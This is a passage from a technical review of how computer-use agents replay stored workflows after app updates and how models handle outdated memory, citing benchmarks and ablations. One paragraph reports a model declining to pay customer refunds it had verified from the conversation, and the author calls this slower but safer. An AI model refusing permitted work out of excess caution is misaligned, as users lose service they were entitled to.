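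ν<sub>k</sub> = 1(*f*<sub>k</sub> ≃ *S*<sub>k</sub>) × 1(*S*<sub>k+1</sub> ≃ *R*<sub>k+1</sub>)

Each factor is 1 if the match holds and 0 otherwise. The control matches if its role and two enclosing elements are unchanged, its label differs at most slightly, and its position has shifted by no more than a tenth of the screen. Two screens match if their elements overlap by at least half. Wu and colleagues call a step "stale-but-walkable" if the control matches but the next screen does not.

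A system can look for a control before tapping it, but can compare the next screen only after the tap. A phone running REBASE therefore executes a stale step once if the step can still run, and a single execution can send a payment. The check is still useful, because without it agents executed 3.7 stale steps per run instead of 0.1. Removing it lowered success only from 93.8% to 90.4%, presumably because later repairs let most of the runs succeed anyway.

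Comparing screens can also miss a step that no longer does its job. If Save now creates a draft, and the draft page shares most of its elements with the old contact page, the step passes. Wu and colleagues count a step as broken only if it fails the two-part check, so their count omits steps that reach a familiar screen but do something different. The releases they chose also don't include any that changed only behavior. Their results from nine app updates are therefore good evidence about visible changes, but almost no evidence about buttons whose effect changed while their appearance stayed the same.

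### Four updates to the contact program

The following example is constructed, and nobody has run it. It takes the program from PreAct's store that adds the contact Emilia Gonzalez and imagines four updates to the contacts app:

- *New identifier.* The Save button looks and works as before, but the developers have renamed it internally.
- *New dialog.* After the user taps Save, the app asks whether to store the contact on the phone or in an online account.
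- *Extra row.* This case needs a variant of the program, because Li's version never picks a person from a list. The variant adds a phone number to an existing contact, whom it opens with the selector "fourth row". The update pins the user's own profile to the top of the list, and the fourth row now belongs to someone else.
- *Draft.* Save keeps its name, identifier and position but now creates a draft, which the user has to confirm on another page.

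Suppose the program runs with no check or with one of three kinds. With no check, replay stops only if an action raises an error. An element check, like PreAct's, confirms that the next control exists. A whole-screen check compares the live screen with the recorded one before and after every action, including the last, and tolerates some differences. A result check searches the saved contacts at the end for the right person with the right number.

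| Update | No check | Element exists | Whole screen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New identifier for Save | Caught: the tap finds no button | Caught before the tap | The screen matches, but the tap then finds no button | The run has already stopped |
| New dialog after Save | Missed | Missed | Caught after the tap | Caught: the contact does not exist |
| Extra row in the list | Missed | Missed | Usually missed, since both people's pages have the same layout | Caught, but only after someone else's record has changed |
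| Save creates a draft | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the draft page looks clearly different | Caught if the check can tell a draft from a saved contact |

Only the harmless update, renaming Save, stops the run in every column. Save still works after the change, so stopping causes an unnecessary call to the model. The check on the element, which most replay tools offer, misses the other three updates.

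PreAct's program misses the dialog because its last state, `contact_saved`, doesn't specify an element to check for. If the compiler had made that state wait for a page showing the new contact's name, the program would have detected the dialog. It might still accept the draft, because a draft page could show the name too.

A check on the whole screen handles the extra row poorly because names are supposed to differ between runs. A strict text comparison would reject a correct replay for any new contact, and a loose one would accept the wrong person's page. Checking the target's own text works better. MobiAgent, by Zhang and colleagues, compares the content at the target's old position with what was there before, so it would detect a different name in the fourth row. Zhang and colleagues intended this check for search results, whose order can change without an update, as it did in HyperAgent's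 flight search. The same check would not detect a problem with the Save button that creates drafts.

Checking each step's result against the values in the current request would catch more of these cases. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (Bai, Zhang and Feng, 2026) describes a phone-agent system that does this by storing each action with the evidence expected before and after it, and checking for both during replay. In the paper's example, the recorded task ordered one milk tea and the new request is for two. The system replays the navigation, sets the quantity to two, and confirms that the screen shows two. After adding the drink to the cart, it checks that the cart holds the right item and quantity, but does not treat that as proof that the order is complete. Bai, Zhang and Feng point out that a change of page is not always enough to show that an action worked.

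The researchers tested the system on real phones after changing the state of the device but not the request. A recorded action can then do the wrong thing even though the software is the same, as when a tap that once turned WiFi on now turns it off. Human judges found that the full system succeeded in 93% to 98% of cases, 38 to 45 percentage points more than plain replay. The researchers added components cumulatively, so this gain can't be credited to the check after each action alone. They also name changed layouts, changed workflows and interrupting dialogs among the variations that can make a stored action invalid. These are the variations an app update is most likely to cause, but the real-phone experiments include none of them.

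Checks also take time, even without a model. On AndroidWorld, reading the interface state before and after actions could take 40% of the total running time.

### PreAct's ablations

Li reports two relevant ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. One removes PreAct's checks at each step, and the other removes its test before storage.

To test the per-step checks, Li compared the normal version of PreAct with one that ran the same kind of program as a flat script, performing each action without first looking at the screen. Both versions repeated 15 AndroidWorld tasks using programs stored on the first attempt, with the same three random seeds.

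| Seed | With per-step checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| 100 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| 1337 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

PreAct solved 0.67 more tasks on average with the checks than without them. Li reports *p* = 0.125, the chance that three fair coin tosses all come up heads, which counts the tied seed as favoring the checks. Dropping the tie, as Li does with a tied pair elsewhere in the paper, leaves two pairs and gives *p* = 0.25. Li's storage test experiment uses the same three seeds, and there PreAct with its checks solved 11, 11 and 10 tasks. Each count differs by one task from the ablation's result for the same seed, which is more than the 0.67-task effect, though some settings may have differed between the experiments.

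According to Li, the screen rarely departs from what the program expects in these short tasks, so the checks have little to catch. The few gains came mostly from camera tasks. Li argues that the checks matter more for how a run fails, because the program halts and hands over to the agent instead of continuing to click. This is plausible and fits the result from REBASE. The number of tasks solved can also hide part of the benefit. Bai, Zhang and Feng note that an agent can take a wrong reused action and repair it before the task ends, so the final score records only a success.

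The storage test had a larger effect. Li had the agent do the same tasks twice, starting each time with an empty store, and measured how many more or fewer tasks it solved on the second run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Paired runs | Change with storage test | Change without | Gap | Solved on second run, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | 5 | +1.2 | −1.4 | 2.6 | 11.0 and 9.6 |
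| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | 5 | +0.2 | −2.4 | 2.6 | 5.2 and 2.8 |
| WebArena (shop admin site) | 12 | 4 | −4.0 | −5.75 | 1.75 | 2.0 and 0 |

The version with the storage test did better in 13 of the 14 paired runs and tied in the other. Li's sign tests give *p* ≈ 0.031 for the phone and desktop tasks and 0.125 for the web tasks. On WebArena, the agent got worse even with the test, because the test rejected most programs and this version of PreAct did not start from scratch when its store had no program to use.

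The gap of 2.6 tasks on AndroidWorld probably overstates the benefit of the storage test. The first run starts from an empty store, so the test should make little difference to it. Yet the agents with the test happened to solve 1.2 fewer tasks on that run, which makes their later improvement look bigger. Comparing only the second runs gives differences of 1.4, 2.4 and 2.0 tasks, all still in favor of the test.

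With the storage test off, Li logged five distinct programs that replayed to their last step, reported success and scored zero:

- a program for adding a contact, which wrote no contact;
- one for creating a folder in a notes app, which did not leave the folder where it belonged;
- one for clearing the Chrome browser's history;
- one for entering a spreadsheet formula;
- one for making a spreadsheet chart.

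Li had removed only the storage test, so the per-step checks still ran, and each program passed them all. These five cases are the paper's most direct evidence that a run can pass every check on an element and still leave the job undone.

Some of the faulty programs did not fail every time. Over five runs, the formula program failed every time, the chart program four times and the Chrome program twice. Li traces the variation in the Chrome case to differences in the browser's state after each reset. A program that works three times out of five will often pass a single test before it is stored.

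All 48 WebArena replays without the storage test (12 tasks in each of four runs) also scored zero. Li treats them as the same fault, but some may have stopped early. He reports elsewhere that many of the WebArena programs the test rejected had completed either none or only 17% of their steps. The tasks were questions such as which product sold best in 2022, and Li attributes the zeros to programs that read values from pages whose content had since changed.

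These experiments cover only 33 different tasks, and Li, the sole author, built the system being tested. The benchmark's evaluator both decides which programs PreAct may store and scores the runs that use them, so the stored programs should be expected to do well.

More importantly for updates, most of the failing programs were wrong when the model wrote them. An update breaks a program that used to work and would have passed the storage test. The gap between the versions with and without the test is therefore weak evidence about stale programs, unless the system repeats the test after each update. The five silent failures are more relevant, because a check that looks for the next text field returns the same result whether a faulty compiler or an application update left the job undone. The WebArena programs are the closest to stale ones in the study, but there the data had changed and the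 software had not.

### Reported failures in automation tools

Public reports of replays that hit the wrong target or falsely report success are few, and most lack detail. One of the clearest is *[fix] ensure selfHeal respects arguments*, a change that Stagehand's developers accepted into the code. In it, miguelg719 (2025) explains that Stagehand's self-healing found the new selector but lost the original action's arguments, such as the text to type, so the arguments were either empty or made up by the model. The step would have entered the wrong input in the right field, and a check that the field existed would have passed. The fix made self-healing reuse the original method and arguments.

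A user's question, *Why Is Stagehand Caching the Wrong Actions or Repeating Old Ones*, describes something closer to a stale replay. When the user reran a script that mixed ordinary code with plain-English instructions, Stagehand sometimes repeated an outdated step or skipped a new one. The user suspected the cache, but this is one report with no confirmed cause, and a mistake in the script could have produced the same symptoms.

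Stagehand's return values make such faults easy to overlook. In the documentation's example, Stagehand returns `success: true` with a message that it clicked the element at a certain XPath. The XPath consists entirely of positions, like the "fourth row" selector in the constructed example. "Success" here means only that the click happened, so a developer who logs it as a completed task could count a failed task as complete.

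Older automation software has the same problem. UiPath, a robotic process automation vendor, lists a known issue in which its simulated clicks no longer have any effect on a certain kind of web element, yet raise no error. UiPath says that the issue is rare, that it was reported as a bug in Chromium (the open-source browser on which Chrome is built), and that switching to another click method avoids it. If a browser change did cause it, that change would not have prompted a re-test in a system that watches only the application's version number.

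mabl, a testing tool that can find a control again after a page changes, has a help page for tests that start to identify the wrong element. It suggests comparing snapshots of the page from the failing run and the last passing one to see which attributes changed. That advice works for software tests because someone has written down the expected result, and a wrong element often makes the test fail. After a silent failure there is no failing run to compare.

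Browserbase writes in *We built caching into Stagehand. Here's how it works* that the hard part of validating a cached action is deciding which changes to a page matter, and that "a wrong cached click is worse than a slow click." That preference is sensible, but the hosted cache compares pages before the click, so it can't detect that a click now has a different effect if the page itself hasn't changed.

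The small number of public reports is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A silent failure is much harder to report than a missing button, because the user first has to discover it and then trace it to an old recording rather than a mistake in the data.

### What a direct test would need

No published experiment has compared the four kinds of check on steps that an update broke. Such a test would start with workflows that work reliably on the old version, and PreAct's Chrome program shows why one successful run is not enough to establish that. Repeating the workflows on the old version would measure how often they fail by chance, and researchers could subtract that rate from the failure rate after the update.

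The test updates would have to include some that change an app's behavior without changing its screen. Wu and colleagues picked releases by comparing accessibility trees, which can't find such updates. Researchers could instead edit the code of an open-source app, for example to make Save create a draft or to change an export's default dates. These invented updates could show what a check misses, but researchers would still need real releases to learn how common each kind of change is.

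Each workflow would run with every kind of check, using the same updates and the same recording. For each stale step, the researchers would record whether the check caught it before the action, after the action or never. They should count the agent's own repairs separately, because those repairs can hide the wrong steps that came before them. It is usually good enough to catch a mistaken draft after the tap, but a mistaken payment needs to be caught before it.

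The judge should read the application's data rather than its screen, and check for unwanted changes as well as the intended one. In the extra-row example, a judge that checks only whether any person's record has the new phone number would approve the run. Winston and colleagues used the REAL benchmark, which compares the application's state before and after a task. That comparison would reveal the change to the wrong person's record.

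The test also needs harmless updates. A check that rejects every changed page would catch all the stale steps but remove the benefit of replay, so false alarms matter as much as misses. The comparison should also include an agent that reasons through each step afresh, because it makes wrong clicks too. Winston and colleagues found that 45% to 50% of errors in web automation came from wrong sequences of actions, such as clicking the wrong element or typing into the wrong field.

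Showing that a check rarely misses stale steps would take more of them than the studies so far have included. If a check catches all of *n* independent stale steps, the highest miss rate *m* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. The nine updates in the REBASE study broke 42 steps, so a check that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of 7%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 steps without a miss. Steps broken by the same release are not independent, so the number needed is higher, and a company that replays payments would probably want a bound well below 5%.

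## Whether a model notices that its stored knowledge is out of date

A check during replay compares the screen with a fixed list of expectations. A model that has the stored workflow in its prompt and can see the live screen could also work out what changed, for example that Save now puts contacts in a new Drafts folder. The case for treating workflows as advice depends on this ability.

The model has to notice that its stored knowledge and the current state disagree, and then act on the current state. If it fails at either, it may do worse with outdated memory than with none. Researchers have tested both abilities, but mostly in games, conversations and collections of facts, so their results may not fully apply to software.

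### A map that goes out of date

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a 64-cell grid of safe ice and deadly holes. The memory held one line of text per cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)", and every line was correct at first. Sun and Zhang then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, leaving at least one route open. The model received the whole current grid at every step before choosing a direction, so the outdated lines only contradicted what it could already see.

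Sun and Zhang supplied the memory in four ways:

- *No memory.* The model receives only the current grid.
- *Raw memory.* The model also receives all 64 lines, unchanged.
- *Self-check.* Before the first move, the model compares all the lines with the grid once and removes those it thinks are wrong.
- *Batched audit.* The model judges the lines ten at a time, and the system deletes the ones it flags.

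In the main test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the grid as text. About 9 of the 64 lines were stale, and each method played 250 games.

| Memory | Reached the goal | Died | Ran out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 28.0% | 43.2% |
| Raw | 14.4% | 74.4% | 11.2% |
| Self-check | 16.0% | 66.0% | 18.0% |
| Batched audit | 32.8% | 31.6% | 35.6% |

GPT-4o was 2.7 times as likely to die with raw memory as with none. Its fatal games with raw memory averaged only 8.5 moves, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, because it walked straight into cells that the memory marked as safe. In one game, it died this way on its ninth move. Without the misleading line, it went around the same hole and reached the goal.

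GPT-4o barely benefited from a single self-check, although it did well when it judged ten lines at a time. The difference was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which died in 34.8% of games after a self-check and 31.2% after an audit. These results suggest asking an agent with a long workflow in its prompt about a few steps at a time.

GPT-4o plays this game badly even without memory, and raw memory did less harm to some other models. In the same setting, the death rate rose from 30.0% to 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6% to 21.6% for GLM-5.1, and from 8% to 12% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

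Sun and Zhang also replaced GPT-4o's audit with perfect labels of which lines were stale. The success rate changed by at most two percentage points in any setting, which could be due to chance. They conclude that once the audit works, the remaining failures come mostly from how the model chooses its moves, but they note that their result does not rule out a benefit from perfect labels.

Working without memory puts an agent at a greater disadvantage in an application than in this game. The game's grid shows everything, so memory can add nothing useful, whereas a stored workflow describes screens the agent has not reached yet, such as the menu that contains the export option. But outdated memory can also be harder to detect in an application. Every hole in the game is visible before the fatal move, but when an update changes only what Save does, there is nothing on the screen for the model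 to notice.

### From text to screenshots

Sun and Zhang used F1 to measure how well models spot stale lines. A model scores close to 1 only if it flags nearly all the stale lines and few of the correct ones. *Repo2Skill-Evo* uses the same measure to score skill updates.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all averaged above 0.88 when the current grid came as text. When the same grid came as an image and the memory stayed in text, Claude lost 0.13, GPT-4o lost 0.60 and GLM fell to 0.067. Qwen still scored 0.887, so the images were legible.

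GLM's answers hardly depended on the image. It flagged 5.0% of the lines that correctly marked a cell as safe and 4.5% of the lines that marked a hole as safe. It gave a confidence of 1.0 for all 6,400 judgments, so filtering out low-confidence answers would have removed none of them. In one case, it wrote that the image "clearly shows" light blue ice where there was a dark hole.

This result matters for computer-use agents because they often work from screenshots. Reading a button's label is a different skill from finding a colored square by its coordinates, so the scores may not carry over, but the pattern could. A model that describes the screen according to its memory might report that Submit is in the toolbar because the stored workflow puts it there. Giving the model the accessibility tree as text may help, since GLM did well with text, but Sun and Zhang did not test any software interfaces.

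### Recognizing a change and acting on it

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, studied conversations in which a later event invalidates an earlier memory without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work, and months later says they have broken a leg. The benchmark has 400 such cases in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each case, Chao and colleagues asked three questions:

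1. A direct question about the old belief, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
2. A request that takes the old belief for granted, such as a bicycle maintenance plan for someone who rides every day.
3. An ordinary request that mentions neither event, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of questions correctly overall, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Gemini's results varied greatly with the question, and also depended on whether the new event concerned the same fact (the user lived in Seattle and is now setting up utilities in Portland) or a related one (the user has a broken leg, which affects riding a bicycle).

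| Question to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old belief still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old belief | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

A stored workflow resembles the second kind of question because each line presupposes the old software's behavior. "Press Save to add the contact" is correct only if Save still adds contacts. A model that could explain the change when asked might still press Save and report that it had added the contact. The cases in the related-facts column resemble an update that leaves only indirect evidence, such as the new Drafts folder.

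A model can also fail to use new evidence that its memory system has retrieved. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the new event for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old belief. In 99.0% of those cases, the model, GPT-4o-mini, answered wrongly.

Chao and colleagues built an alternative, CupMem, which decides which old entries to retire when new evidence arrives instead of leaving the conflict to the model that answers. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it still answered only 32% of ordinary requests correctly when the change concerned the same fact, and 43% when it concerned a related one. For workflows, this approach would mean marking a step as obsolete as soon as one run shows it is broken, so that the next run does not have to detect the conflict again.

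STALE is probably harder than noticing a visible update, because the evidence of the change can be more than 100,000 tokens away from the question, whereas an agent has the changed screen in front of it. Errors are rarer when the evidence is nearby. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash received everything it needed to answer 306 questions and got 36 wrong. Two judge models agreed that 16 of these errors, or about 5% of all questions, came from losing track of the current state. People who checked such labels tended to attribute errors to this cause less often than the models did.

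Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether agents use updated facts when performing tasks, rather than just when answering questions. The agents used software tools for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. One session establishes a fact, such as an agreed refund, a later session may revise it, and a final task depends on the latest value. In 55 tasks with revised facts, a retrieval system gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct value, but the model acted on it in only 30. The 45% failure rate is slightly overstated, because the automatic measure sometimes missed a value that the agent had used in a different format.

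Caution can look like the same failure. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full history in a customer-support test, it succeeded on 75% of the tasks that depended on memory, while the three main models succeeded on all of them. Opus quoted the remembered refund amounts correctly but declined to pay, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages confirming what the user had said. This result comes from one test of 50 sessions. A model this careful might also hesitate to follow a workflow that an agent wrote for itself, and that would make it slower but safer after an update.

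### Old and new versions side by side

Most memory systems return the records whose text is most similar to the request. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests how this works for facts that change. If the store contains a record that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for one team and a later record that he rides for another, both match the question "which team does he ride for now?" about equally well. The benchmark contains 892 real facts of this kind, with dates from Wikidata. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, similarity search returned the outdated version first 53.0% of the time.

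Stored workflows have the same weakness. An agent might record how to export the monthly sales report in March and again in September, after an update moved the Export button. Both records have the same title, application and goal, and a request for the sales report doesn't specify the version, so similarity gives the system no reason to prefer the September record. This can happen in several systems. Agent Workflow Memory adds workflows without removing old ones, MAGNET can keep several for one goal, and MobiMem can save a new path as an alternative to the old one.

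Sorting the results by date does not always make a model's answers more accurate, because the model still receives the old version lower in the list. Murshed reranked the two closest statements to put the newer one first, and the current version then came first 92.5% of the time. With this change, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7% for GLM-4.6 but fell from 55.8% to 32.9% for Qwen2.5-14B.

To isolate the effect of leftover old versions, Murshed compared two stores that returned the same statement first for every question. That statement was the current version 98.9% of the time. One store still had the old versions further down the list, and the other had overwritten them.

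| Model and prompt | Old versions kept | Old versions overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, no dates | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, dates shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, dates shown | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Showing the year next to each statement removed nearly all of the harm, with almost no downside. A system that stores workflows should therefore show the model each workflow's recording date.

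Dates are less reliable for software than for the facts in StaleBench, where the newest statement is always the current one. During a staged rollout, the newest workflow may describe a version that the user does not have yet. A version number would identify the right workflow, and REBASE stores its repairs by version number, but many web applications do not display their version.

A system can overwrite an old record only if it recognizes that the new one covers the same task. In StaleBench, a common method that treats sufficiently similar statements as versions of one fact put the current version first 85.9% of the time. That figure fell to 51.3% when later statements used a short form of the name. Two descriptions of the same task, such as "Export monthly sales" and "Download last month's figures", could be equally hard to match. Overwriting also discards the old rule for anyone who still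 needs it, so Xu and colleagues' EvoMem saves a history of changes.

Unlike the models in StaleBench, which had no way to check the facts, a computer-use agent can look at the screen. If the toolbar no longer has an Export button, the model can see that the March record is wrong. But if only the default dates in the export dialog have changed, both records may fit the screen until the agent reads the dates. If the dialog does not show them, the age of the record is the only clue.

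*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better models solve the problem. Its benchmark, AgingBench, simulates 50 sessions in settings such as software planning and personal scheduling, revises some facts along the way, and counts how often the agent answers with an outdated value.

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 57% | 54% |
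| MemoryOS | 87% | 85% |
| SimpleMem | 43% | 9% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 50% | 6% |
| Notes that the system keeps condensing | 19% | 4% |

The newer model helped a lot when it wrote the memory, but hardly at all when a search chose what it read. Condensing the notes kept the revised facts current, but by the last checkpoint the GPT-4o-mini notes had lost 88% of the facts that never changed, and the GPT-6-luna notes had lost 97%. A workflow store that rewrites itself after every run could also lose steps that still work.

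These figures come from direct questions. When Zhu and colleagues embedded the same questions in tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's gym, accuracy fell. Most wrong drafts looked complete, and only a minority of wrong replies asked the user for the missing information. Computer-use agents receive tasks, so direct questions probably overstate how good their memory is. However, AgingBench changes facts that come up in conversation, not interfaces.

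### When outdated memory is worse than none

In FrozenLake, the agent already has all the information it needs. At the other extreme, Mishra and Mishra designed tasks that an agent cannot complete without a remembered fact. Their agents almost never succeeded on these tasks without memory, so even a partly wrong memory was better than none.

Mishra and Mishra did find that stale records caused harm. In customer-support tests, they injected outdated records at a rate of 30% and compared success rates with those of an agent with clean memory. A system that combined a fact store with similarity search lost 25 percentage points, the only loss that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A fact store filled by a model lost 20 points. An earlier version that used hand-written rules to extract facts lost at most 5, because the rules rejected many of the corrupted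 records.

Computer-use tasks fall between these extremes, since an agent can often manage without a workflow but does better with a good one. Of the figures here, only those from Wu and colleagues come from real application updates. On all nine apps, an agent with records from the old version succeeded less often than one without records. The average loss ranged from 8.4 points when an update moved controls to 12.7 points when it added a dialog or permission request. Records made on the new version raised success by 45.6 points.

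These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many records can go stale before a store does more harm than good. Success was 47.7% without records, about 93.3% with fresh records and 37.6% with stale ones. If a share *q* of the records is still right and the agent cannot tell which, success with records is higher on average when

93.3*q* + 37.6(1 − *q*) > 47.7

This holds when *q* is above about 18%, so a store can be mostly stale and still improve the average. But the average does not reflect how serious each failure is. Stale records may lead an agent to pay the wrong person in a case where, without records, it might have given up.

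Memory that does not fit the current task is not always harmful. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a shopping procedure that told it to find the cheapest item in each category and add up the prices. The new tasks changed the quantities, presented the products differently, or added a discount for buying certain items together, so that choosing the cheapest items no longer gave the lowest total. In 32 runs, the model never made the mistake that the old procedure would have caused.

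Cao argues that a mismatched memory, an error, and an error caused by the memory are separate things, and that researchers should compare each result with a run without memory. For example, on one task in an earlier pilot, the model chose products costing $36.80 when given either of two stored procedures, and made the correct $20.00 selection when given neither. However, 18 follow-up runs did not reveal a consistent cause.

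Cao's tasks put all the information in one short prompt and required only one decision. This can't fully explain the good result, because the FrozenLake grid was just as explicit and GPT-4o still walked into the holes. But that game had 64 lines of memory and many moves, which is closer to what a computer-use agent faces. In the DeltaReplay and Darwinian Memory experiments, where agents worked through many screens, records that were merely irrelevant also lowered success.

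### Tests that change the software itself

None of these studies gives a model an old written workflow and then has it operate a new version of a real application, though a few studies come close. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that tests of memory for graphical interfaces are weak on conflicting histories and interface changes.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) covers software environments, including online shops, forums and administration sites. Its 451 questions test five abilities, two of which bear on stale knowledge: tracking states that change and recognizing a false premise in a question. Models without access to the recorded runs scored at most 14.1%, so the answers depend on experience with these sites. The best system used a coding agent to search the recordings and scored 74.9% on the smaller version of the benchmark and 70.1% on the larger.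 These scores are averages over all five abilities and measure question answering, so they do not show whether an agent would act correctly on a changed site.

*GLOVE* (2026) changes a simulated shop while an agent is using it. An unexpected advertisement page appears after the agent selects "Buy Now", and the correct button changes from one phase of the test to the next. The agent has to discover through its own actions that what it remembers no longer works. This resembles an update that changes what a button does, but the change is invented and affects one page of a benchmark shop.

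Cao also describes work on six versions of a shopping site from TimeWarp, a benchmark that supplies historical versions of web interfaces. The code that searched the site and read its prices needed repairs for three versions, while the written shopping procedure reportedly needed none. This supports the idea that plain-language advice outlasts code, but the evidence is a record of one person's development work with an AI assistant, and the program never read the stored procedure.

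Wu and colleagues found that agents noticed a mismatch three steps late after real updates, but the phone mainly executed the recorded steps, so this is weak evidence about a model that reads the same steps as advice. In a more relevant ablation, they gave the phone's 8-billion-parameter model repairs as written guidance instead of as steps to execute, and success fell from 93.8% to 80.4%. The guidance described the new version correctly, so a small model may have trouble following even up-to-date advice.

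## What falling back to fresh reasoning costs, and when stored workflows still pay

When a check fails during replay, or the model detects that a stored step no longer fits, the agent has to finish the task with fresh reasoning. This fallback often takes as long as a run without a stored workflow, and it can take longer because the failed replay used up time and may have left the application partly changed.

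### Handing over a half-finished task

When a system falls back to fresh reasoning, the agent can continue from the screen where replay stopped or start over. PreAct has the agent continue, so if replay has already opened the right form and filled in three fields, the agent only has to do the rest.

Continuing from the current screen is risky when the problem began before the check that caught it. Suppose an update reorders an address form, and replay types the street into the city field two steps before a check fails. An agent that continues from that screen may assume the filled fields are correct. Restarting clears the mistake if the application discards unsent forms, but it repeats every step and does not undo anything the application has saved. A sensible rule would be to continue only if each completed step passed a check on its result, and otherwise to return to a known screen, such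 as the application's home page.

Stopping a replay early can be better than finishing it. PreAct's faulty program for making a spreadsheet chart failed whenever it ran to its last step. But in one run, replay stopped after 8% of the program, and the agent took over and completed the task.

Some steps are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a switch to "on" is idempotent, but sending a message is not. If replay presses Send and the next check fails, continuing or restarting won't show whether the message went out. Li points out that ordinary replay and the storage test both rely on tasks being safe to repeat.

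To avoid sending a message twice, a system could make a log entry before and after each step that it can't undo. If the log shows that replay pressed Send but not what happened next, the agent should check the Sent folder before it does anything else. If the application keeps no such record, the agent should ask the user.

Running several attempts in parallel makes duplicate actions more likely. The scheduler that Winston and colleagues built can give the same task to several workers and keep the first result, which they call hedging. They found that it suited tasks such as "forward the first two emails and delete the originals", because a single worker often got stuck. They ran it in sandboxed benchmarks, but in a live mailbox several workers could each forward the emails, so a fallback should hedge only tasks that read information and change nothing.

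Another design choice is whether to show the agent the plan that just failed. DeltaReplay leaves the plan out, EchoPath sometimes includes it, and the planner that Winston and colleagues built drops only the failed tool.

The closest evidence on this choice comes from *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark with three websites in six versions each. To collect training examples, Ishmam and Marino gave GPT-5 a written plan for each task. People had refined the plans on one version of each site, adding checkpoints and leaving out version-specific details. GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of 768 runs (98.6%) across all six versions. Without the human refinement, it succeeded in 60–70% of runs on a subset of the tasks. The method also supplied the expected answer, so these are not ordinary success rates.

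The gap suggests that a plan helps if it describes goals and checkpoints instead of clicks. But these plans had been corrected by hand, while a plan that has just failed contains at least one wrong step. Outdated lines in a prompt can make an agent do worse than no memory at all, so it is probably safer to pass on the goal, the checkpoints already reached and a note of which step failed, and to leave out the old selectors.

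The fallback also needs a step limit. When Li limited runs to 20 to 30 steps, depending on the task, the agent solved an average of 9.8 of 15 phone tasks, compared with 11.6 under a limit of 60, but failing runs took about 30% less time. If replayed steps count toward the limit, the agent that takes over has fewer left, so the fallback should have its own limit.

### When to replace the stored workflow

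After a successful fallback, the system has a record of what works now. Replacing the old record immediately makes sense if the update is permanent, but during an A/B test or a staged rollout, the old screen may return on the next run.

Suppose a company's agents share one store, and each run has a chance *a* of getting the new design. If the system overwrites the record after every mismatch, the store holds the design from the previous run. The next run misses if it gets the other design, which happens with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). With an even split, half of all runs miss. If 10% of runs get the new design, 18% miss, whereas a system that never updated its record would miss only 10%. Overwriting therefore causes more misses than keeping the old record as long as fewer than half of runs get the new design.

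Keeping both records avoids nearly all of these misses and takes little storage. The system can pick the record whose check matches the live screen. If the designs differ only in a later step, the program needs a branch there, which PreAct's format allows. An old record could be dropped after, say, a month or two without a match. This method fails if the two designs look alike but behave differently, because no check on the screen can tell them apart.

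Current tools do less to preserve old workflows. PreAct replaces the old program. Browserbase says its cache updates itself after a page changes, but doesn't say whether it keeps the old entry. Winston and colleagues report no test in which an old screen came back.

A single failed check does not prove that the software has changed, because a slow connection or a one-off notice can also cause one. Waiting for a second failure before retiring a record means one more fallback, but that is a smaller loss than discarding a program that still works.

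### PreAct, Muscle-Mem and Workflow-Use on the same tasks

Li compared PreAct with two other replay tools on 12 question-answering tasks from WebArena, set on a shop's admin site. Each system did the tasks twice, starting with nothing stored, and repeated this four times. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

| System | Solved on first run | Solved on second run |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle-Mem | 7.0 | 6.25 |
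| Workflow-Use | 7.0 | 0 |
| PreAct without the storage test | 5.75 | 0 |
| PreAct with the storage test | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| PreAct with the storage test and a fresh run after a rejection | 7.25 | 6.25 |

Muscle-Mem beat the original version of PreAct by more than three to one on the second run, but not because it replayed more reliably. Between 50% and 67% of its attempts were cache misses. On a typical miss, the replay waited about 30 seconds for a missing selector before timing out, and then the agent solved the task from scratch.

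PreAct's storage test had rejected about 83% of the programs, correctly in Li's view, so the system had little to replay on the second run. It stopped instead of calling the agent, and in two of the four repetitions it solved no tasks.

Li then changed PreAct to run the agent afresh whenever the test had rejected every program for a task. The second-run score rose from 2.0 to 6.25, the same as Muscle-Mem's. The test still rejected faulty programs, so the gain came from the agent solving tasks again. The second run used about 65,000 tokens and the first about 50,000, so PreAct's memory saved no tokens on these tasks.

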